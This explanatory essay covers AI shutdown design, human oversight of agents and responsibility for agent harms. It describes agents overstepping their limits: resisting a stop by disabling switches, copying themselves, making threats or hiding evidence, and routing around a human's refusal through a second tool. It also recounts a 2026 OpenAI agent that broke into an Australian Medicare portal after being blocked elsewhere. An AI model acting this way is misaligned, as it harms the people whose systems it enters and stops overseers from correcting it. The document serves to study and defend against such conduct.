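Incomplete preferences also have a theoretical drawback. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that sufficiently rich incomplete preferences cannot satisfy two attractive principles, Independence and Negative Dominance, together. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Negative Dominance requires that if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it also prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Designers would have to give up at least one, which makes it harder to say how the agent should behave under uncertainty.

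### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues instead rank the stop command above everything else. They argue that an ordinary scale of value cannot express the rule that an agent must never evade a shutdown. If the designer sets a penalty of one million points for evasion, an agent that expects to gain two million by carrying on will evade the shutdown. A larger penalty only raises the gain needed to make evasion worthwhile, so to rule out evasion the penalty would have to be infinitely large compared with the value of any task.

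Their solution is a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction about shutting down, and considers the value of the task only to break ties. Obeying means stopping after "shut down" and carrying on after "don't shut down". In their model, this makes an agent both useful and willing to stop. They admit that the idea, though simple, is hard for a system to learn from data about people's preferences.

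Absolute priority can also have absurd results. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that the smallest gain on the first priority outweighs any gain on the second. Suppose the invoice agent's first priority is the probability that it will obey a future stop command. The agent would leave every supplier unpaid to cut the chance of missing a command from one in a million to one in two million. The designer could have the agent ignore very small differences, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience is acceptable, a decision that absolute priority was supposed to make unnecessary.

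*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which also uses a lexicographic design, shows that accepting human correction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. A self-driving car that obeys a stop command in the fast lane of a motorway, for example, may cause a crash. Perez points out that Benavoli and colleagues make their solution conditional on surrounding infrastructure that can bring the system to a safe state.

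Perez also describes Vincent Conitzer's proposal to give a system the primary goal of being switched off and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system does useful work only while it is too weak to shut itself down. If it becomes able to defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. The scheme works only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which Conitzer has to assume.

### What the firm needs if the agent won't cooperate

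The firm with the invoice agent can't rely on any of these designs to guarantee that the agent will accept being stopped. It did not train the model and cannot check whether the model's preferences match the assumptions of a proof. A model that accepts being stopped is still worth having, but the firm's stop procedure should not depend on that acceptance. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

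The Third Theorem also suggests that it is safer to make tampering with the stop impossible, where the firm can, than to make the agent give up more in order to tamper, which may not deter a sufficiently patient agent. Thornley mentions several ways an agent might resist a stop, including disabling the switch, copying itself to other servers, blocking access to its power source, and making promises or threats. The list should also include leaving the work to helpers and hiding evidence that something is wrong.

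| How the agent might avoid a stop | What the firm has to keep out of its reach |
|---|---|
| Disabling the switch | The payment gate and every account that can change its settings |
| Copying itself to another server | Logins that can start or rent servers, and any bank credentials a copy could use |
| Blocking access to its power or machines | Administrator rights over the computers it runs on |
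| Leaving the work to helpers | The power to issue credentials, so that every helper has a login the firm can cancel |
| Hiding evidence that something is wrong | The gate's log and the bank's records |
| Making promises or threats | The rule for when staff must pause it |

An agent can be perfectly obedient and still leave subagents running. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts a system as shut down only when any subagents have also stopped.

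Promises and threats are the hardest to guard against, because they work on people rather than software. If the clerk is about to stop the agent, it might warn her that a pause will cost the firm €30,000 in late fees, and she may be unable to check this before deciding. A rule that she pauses first and investigates afterwards would spare her from judging the agent's argument on the spot, if she is willing to follow it.

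## Whether people can use the controls they are given

A rule that the clerk must pause the agent before investigating helps only if she notices that something is wrong and is prepared to act. The fifth of the seven criteria is that the people who hold the controls have the time, knowledge and standing to use them. A firm can appear to meet this criterion just by naming an overseer.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

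Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if she has:

- **causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- **epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it;
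- **self-control:** she can decide on any course open to her and carry it out;
- **fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

Someone can hold the job and lack any of these. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to change something, such as a broken stop button. A refusal can also become a pseudo-option. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. If the clerk refuses a payment and the agent sends it through a second tool, she had no causal power over the payment.

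People who supervise coding agents often lack epistemic access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. The prompt does not show that code, so the user is free to refuse but has no basis for deciding whether to.

Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, even if she has a working button and knows when to press it. Their example for intentions is a personnel manager who must check hiring software for unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. Her two duties conflict because correcting an unfair ranking may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. The invoice clerk has a similar conflict if her manager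 judges her by how many invoices she clears.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

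By design, the definition does not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts. A firm therefore cannot use it to work out how many invoices are too many for one clerk, which depends on how people behave when they supervise machines.

### Bias, vigilance, skill and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Experts are also susceptible, and training reduces the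 bias but does not eliminate it.

Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention when little happens. It gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, because it is reasonable to attend to other things when a machine nearly always works. After a long period without bad consequences, people may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Making people look at the task does not solve this. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers at Volvo Cars supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not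 prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. By analogy, a clerk who has to scroll through each invoice before approving it might still not expect a forgery.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, so it can cause even a sceptical, alert overseer to fail. Green cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which holds that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and let skills decay. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Both sources give reason to take deskilling seriously, but they do not show how quickly skills decay in office work such as checking invoices.

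Frequent approval requests cause approval fatigue. Someone who distrusts an agent may still click through its 200th prompt to get on with her work, and *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Because all 290 reports describe failures, they can't be used to estimate how often review prevents one.

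| Mechanism | At the clerk's desk | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She takes the agent's green tick as proof that an invoice is genuine | Recording her own view before she sees the agent's |
| Loss of vigilance | After a quiet month, she looks at invoices without expecting a forgery | Forgeries that the firm plants as a test |
| Deskilling | She forgets how to match an invoice to a delivery | Processing some invoices by hand |
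| Approval fatigue | She clicks "approve" to get home on time | Fewer requests, with better information in each |

Sterz and colleagues report some experimental evidence that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters automation bias, though users like such systems less.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

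| Performance of people and AI together | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

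These results are discouraging for oversight, since firms often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. But the experiments used measures such as average accuracy, and an overseer's main job may be to stop a rare disaster. A clerk who wrongly delays a few good invoices each week lowers the average, but she may still be worth employing if she stops one large fraud. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

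In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of the participants had no chance to learn. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions with feedback on the correct answers. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. When people received both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse (g = −0.31). No study compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

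The clerk would probably learn from finding out which of the payments she approved were bad. But a fraud may take weeks to discover, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed feedback makes learning harder.

### How people review agents' requests

The most detailed figures on approvals come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of requests to perform an action. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. They may simply want something different from what a plan proposes, but they evidently do more than click "yes" when they have a whole plan to consider.

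Anthropic also tested users' attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier rather than the user checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

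The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later responses. More importantly, the report omits how often auto mode blocked safe commands. Without that rate, the share of unsafe commands it caught is hard to judge, because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of them.

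Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the modes may not explain the difference.

People can approve fewer actions without paying less attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems, which works only if they can stop the agent in time.

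### Can an overseer make a bad system acceptable?

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. American judges, for example, often depart from software risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

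He also argues that such policies can do harm by legitimising flawed systems. Officials who doubt that an algorithm is accurate or fair approve it on condition that a person can overrule it. If that person cannot reliably correct its errors, the original problem remains, but the officials feel less pressure to fix it. The person also tends to get the blame.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that judges have no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the Court's concerns about errors and due process still apply.

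He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The evidence may be less one-sided than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. He also accepts that it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. Berger and colleagues' findings suggest there may be considerable room for improvement.

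Another reply is that the law can require effective oversight. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and Sterz and colleagues interpret this requirement as a minimum standard. But unless somebody tests whether an overseer meets that standard, a person who oversees the system in name only may be accepted as meeting it.

These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They do much less to weaken his argument about legitimacy, which applies whenever an organisation relies on oversight it has not tested. If the finance director doubts that the agent can handle changed bank details, being told that the clerk approves every payment should not settle that doubt until the firm knows which errors she catches.

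### Approving everything

With 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check of the order, the delivery and the bank details takes six minutes, the clerk can do 80 in a day, with no time left for the other 320. Checking all 400 would take five clerks a full day.

Fatigue makes this worse. At 72 seconds each, she reaches her fiftieth invoice after exactly an hour. If she caught 17% of bad payments up to that point and 5% afterwards, like Anthropic's testers, her average for the day would be:

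(50 × 17% + 350 × 5%) / 400 = 6.5%

If ten of the day's payments were bad, a clerk who did only as well as the testers would stop fewer than one on average. A trained clerk may do much better with invoices than the testers did with commands, but that is not a safe assumption.

People also find ways to avoid such a workload. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If a firm requires approval for every action, its staff may therefore bypass the checks entirely.

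### Approving only what is costly or irreversible

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats continuous human oversight of everything as impractical at scale. It recommends that organisations using agents require human approval at significant checkpoints. These include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent using a database outside its normal work. Users may add their own checkpoints. If no supervisor is available to approve an action, the default should be to refuse it.

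Read literally, this would send all 400 payments back to the clerk, because IMDA lists payments as irreversible. But elsewhere the framework describes a person approving only payments above a set amount. The graded scheme described earlier, in which the clerk reviews 40 payments a day at twelve minutes each, follows that approach.

IMDA also recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. In one of IMDA's examples, Tencent's coding agent can read files without approval but must ask the user before running commands, and it explains complex commands in plain language. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks suspicious, the agent can ask again.

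The company examples show that firms can work this way, but not how many errors reviewers catch. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session, which is indirect evidence that fewer requests would help. But even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the clerk also needs better information and enough time to use it.

Enforced limits on what an agent can access can further reduce approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

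### Letting AI choose what people review

The firm could instead have a second AI system check every payment and send the clerk only the suspicious ones. Anthropic compared people working alone with a classifier working alone, which does not quite test this arrangement. Auto mode makes most decisions without the user and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

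Sterz and colleagues describe a design that divides the work between an AI and a person. The AI proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this made their joint decisions more accurate.

Researchers who review scientific literature also use AI to select studies for people to check. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that such tools generally find 87.8–95.8% of the relevant studies and set aside 44.2–80.9% of the irrelevant ones. If a tool for invoices performed similarly and flagged nine of the day's ten bad payments, it would also flag between 74 and 218 of the 390 good ones.

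| Approach | Payments the clerk reviews in a day | Time for each | What she does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 400 | 72 seconds | Nothing, in principle |
| Approve only costly or unusual payments | 40 | 12 minutes | 360 small payments from known suppliers |
| Review what an AI system flags | 83 to 227 | About 2 to 6 minutes | One bad payment in ten, and many good ones |

A fraudster will try to get past the screening system, while scientists reporting a study have no reason to. Anthropic commissioned a test with planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But those models resisted nearly all such attacks even without auto mode (the average success rate was 0.09%), so the test shows little about what the screening added. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

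The firm can combine the last two approaches. The clerk would approve every new supplier and every change of bank details, whether or not the screening system flags them, and would also see the smaller payments it flags. She would still need to check a random sample of the rest to find out what the system misses.

### Testing the overseer's job

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse or change an action and how long they take, since few refusals and quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Both measures are ambiguous, because if only four of 400 payments are bad, a clerk who makes no mistakes will still approve 99% of them. The firm would learn more by copying Anthropic's experiment and planting forged invoices that the gate will block from payment. This would show what share the clerk catches and give her the prompt feedback that real frauds rarely provide. If she misses half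 of them, the firm should give her fewer invoices or better information before it relies on her approval.

The firm also has to make it easy for her to refuse. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrules the system may let a doubtful decision stand because she cannot fully explain her doubt. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests firms can ask for a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects. That would at least make approving a suspicious payment as much work as stopping it.

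## Who answers for what the system did

Even a good clerk will miss some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's invoices as forgeries for two months, nobody looks into it, and the supplier goes bankrupt. The sixth of the seven criteria requires identifiable people and institutions to answer for what the agent does, but "who is responsible?" can mean four different things.

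| Kind of responsibility | What it asks | The bankrupt supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What brought the harm about? | The agent's rejections, and the lack of any check on them |
| Blameworthiness | Who deserves criticism? | Perhaps a manager who knew that the agent handled unusual layouts badly |
| Answerability | Who has to explain, and to whom? | The finance manager, to the directors and the supplier |
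| Legal liability | Who has to pay or face punishment? | The firm, which still owes the money |

A clerk who filed away the supplier's complaint helped cause the bankruptcy, but she may not deserve blame if her manager had told her to trust the agent's rejections. A new finance manager may have to explain her predecessor's decision. The firm owes the money even if nobody there did anything wrong.

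Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that kinds of legal responsibility also differ in how much control they require. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well. A court may therefore have good grounds to make a firm pay damages even when it has no grounds to convict any of the firm's employees.

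### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator answers for using it against the instructions. Matthias argued that a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division. Its maker did not write the rules it now follows, and its operator cannot know what they have become. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

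1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that much control over a learning system or can foresee what it will do.
3. So nobody is fairly to blame for the harm it causes.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007, asking whether the programmer, the commander or the weapon itself could be held responsible for a death. He compared the programmer to a parent, who is not to blame for what a grown child does. The commander gives the order to deploy, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less that order determines whom it kills. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow also argued, in Veluwenkamp's summary, that humanitarian law requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death, so armies may not use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible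 for the deaths it causes.

The second premise fits current AI agents less well than the machines Matthias had in mind. Most language models do not learn while people use them, because the developer fixes the model at the end of training and changes it only by releasing a new version. The developer therefore keeps more control than Matthias supposed. But a fixed model can still be hard to predict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list opacity, separately from learning, as a feature of AI that makes responsibility hard to assign, because even a system's programmers may be unable to explain or predict its decisions.

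### How well do the premises hold up?

The first premise is plausible only if control and foresight can come from earlier choices, as they do for the drunk driver. The foresight need not be detailed. A zookeeper who leaves a cage open is to blame for what the tiger does, although he could not have predicted which visitor it would bite. Similarly, a manager who lets an agent reject invoices without giving suppliers a way to complain can foresee that it will treat some of them unfairly.

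This weakens the second premise too, because people make many decisions before an agent acts. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, the founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, says that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it", such as a task, a login or a tool. But those decisions may all have been reasonable. If the developer tested the agent on unusual layouts, the firm sampled its rejections, and the supplier's invoices failed for a reason nobody had seen before, then the people who made those decisions did nothing wrong. This still leaves a responsibility gap, though a much smaller one than Matthias described.

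A second reply is that the argument only considers individuals. An institution might be at fault even if none of its employees is, for example because its departments never shared what they knew. Unlike Sparrow's weapon, a firm can also pay compensation, apologise and change its procedures. But some people doubt that a company can deserve blame in the way a person can, and a fine may fall on shareholders or customers who had no say. Blaming "the company" may also, in practice, spare a manager who should have known better. Institutional responsibility therefore works best alongside individual responsibility.

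Strict liability assigns the cost of harm without requiring anyone to be at fault. Veluwenkamp cites a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to treat the drivers of self-driving cars as collectively responsible, which arguably justifies a compulsory tax or insurance. Suppose 1,000 firms use invoice agents, and ten times a year an agent does €50,000 of damage to a supplier through nobody's fault. An annual levy of €500 per firm would compensate the suppliers in full, and compensation is often what victims need most. However, a flat levy gives firms little reason to improve, so the amount should depend on each firm's controls and record.

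A family whose relative died because of a machine's error may also want somebody to admit that it should not have happened, and an insurer can compensate them without anyone admitting this.

Veluwenkamp names several other philosophers who doubt that gaps are bad, and several who doubt that they exist. If lightning burns down a warehouse, nobody is to blame, and we do not think that morality has failed. A harm that no reasonable care would have prevented may be similar. John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. When a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, whoever chooses has to live with having turned one away, and letting a machine choose could spare people that burden.

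This reply has some force when every option seriously wrongs somebody, but few decisions that firms hand to agents are like that. Whether to pay a supplier usually has a right answer, and a firm that called its errors tragic would mostly be excusing itself. Unlike an agent, lightning also has no owner who profits from it. The argument for a gap therefore shows that there may be nobody to blame for some harms, but it gives no reason to excuse everyone from explaining them or paying for them.

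### Many hands

In practice, it is more often hard to say who is responsible because many people each contributed a little to the decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. Several people may each be slightly at fault, which distinguishes it from a responsibility gap, where nobody is at fault.

Suppose four checks stand between the agent's mistake and the supplier's bankruptcy: the developer's tests, a manager's weekly sample, the clerk's review and a complaints line. Each misses 10% of mistakes. If the checks are independent, all four miss a given mistake once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). Now suppose everyone gets slightly careless, and each check misses 30%. One lapse alone would raise the risk to 3 in 10,000, but all four together raise it to 81 in 10,000 (0.3⁴). Each person can truthfully say that their own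 lapse only tripled a tiny risk, even though the supplier's risk became 81 times as high.

AI makes this worse because the contributors often work for different companies and know different things. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that responsibility can become so diffuse that no one feels morally engaged. The usual remedy is to assign duties in advance, so that an investigator can ask whether each person fulfilled theirs instead of dividing up responsibility for the outcome.

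### The moral crumple zone

When no one has been assigned responsibility for what a system does, people tend to blame whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

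One of her cases is the self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

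Vasquez was partly to blame, because she was supposed to watch the road and did not. US accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the loss of attention that automation predictably causes. Uber had much more power over that risk than she did, yet only she got a criminal record.

The clerk with 400 approvals a day is in a similar position. Her name is on every payment, so investigators who start from the log will reach her first. They should also ask who set her workload. One way to recognise a crumple zone is to compare each person's share of the blame with their share of the power to prevent the harm.

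### How to make attribution possible

The firm can settle much of this in advance by naming an owner for each agent. Since responsibility should match power, the owner should be one person who can switch the agent off, change its limits and pay for more staff. A committee would bring back the problem of many hands, and a junior employee would become a new crumple zone. For the invoice agent, the finance manager is a better choice than the clerk. When an owner leaves, the firm has to name a new one and update the record.

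An agent identifier links an action to a particular running agent, the version of the model and the organisation that deployed it. It helps outsiders find who is responsible for an agent, as the register of owners does for people inside the firm. If an agent's traffic carries an identifier, its victim knows whom to contact. Hugging Face lacked that information when it was the victim in July.

But anyone can write a false name on a message. Authenticated delegation adds proof that a person or firm really authorised the agent, and for the invoice agent it could work like this:

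1. The firm issues a digital credential that names the agent, the manager who authorised it, the €5,000 limit and an expiry date. It signs the credential with a secret key.
2. The agent presents the credential to the bank with each payment request.
3. The bank uses the firm's public key to confirm that the firm issued the credential and that nobody has altered it.
4. The bank checks that the request falls within the limit and that the firm has not withdrawn the credential.
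5. If the agent passes work to a helper, the helper gets its own credential, with narrower limits and a link back to the first.

An investigator can then trace any payment through the helper and the agent to the manager. But somebody who steals the firm's secret key can still issue convincing credentials, and a valid credential proves only that the manager authorised the agent, not that a payment was right. An agent that breaks into a system won't present a credential. Developers can partly make up for this by sending all their agents' test traffic through published network addresses, although this fails if an agent finds another way out.

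### What the law provides

The EU's AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. An employer that uses hiring software must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software in decisions about them. The requirement to provide authority and support is useful because it puts part of the duty on the employer and not only on the recruiter. But these duties do not apply until December 2027. A regulator enforces them, and the Act gives a rejected applicant no right to damages.

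The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect without proof of fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect under certain conditions. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to change their national laws. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

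This only partly addresses harm that nobody could have foreseen, because a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. The bankrupt supplier would get nothing because its loss was purely financial. It would have to sue on its contract or prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

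Since January 2026, a defendant in a California civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore rules out the crudest version of the responsibility gap and leaves courts to decide case by case whether a harm was foreseeable. An audit duty, such as the one in Illinois, can produce evidence about a company's practices before anybody sues, but it does not determine who pays damages.

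### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, running without the usual safeguards of a public product, was asked to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

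| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
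| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government announces its response |

OpenAI took about four weeks to pass on what it had recorded, and the news took another nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. Albanese criticised the company's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

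Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for the company before a parliamentary committee on AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. He added that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

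Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that Australian law let them decide whether to notify anybody, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. So OpenAI answered to Parliament only because it had chosen to report itself, and a company that kept quiet might have faced no questions.

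The government also had to answer. Its minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. They show that an official at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. There may have been good security reasons for this, but it would also have let the two organisations with the most to explain decide together when the public found out.

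The breach had not led to a prosecution by November. Albanese's inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). But Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), citing Australian media, reports that OpenAI had probably committed no offence under current law, and that the federal police opened no case because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government had known about the breach since September and could have made that report itself.

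The law fits the case badly for the reason Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give. In Australia, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and a prosecutor cannot simply attribute the agent's persistence to an employee.

That leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame. Blame is easier to assign for the late notice, since people at the company knew about the breach and decided when to report it. Blame for the breach itself depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen it. In late May, about three weeks before the breach, one of OpenAI's teams had seen other agents reach the internet without permission. This was evidence that the company's agents would work around restrictions, though it was not a warning about government websites, and the Medicare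 agent's task involved online research anyway. Still, the earlier incident makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose full report it has not published. It plans a bill in 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes weaker wording, under which the government would only have to "consider" such a duty.

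The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit it if a model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone meant the agent to break in, so the offence would close much of the gap in criminal law without punishing careful companies, though it would come too late to apply to the June breach.

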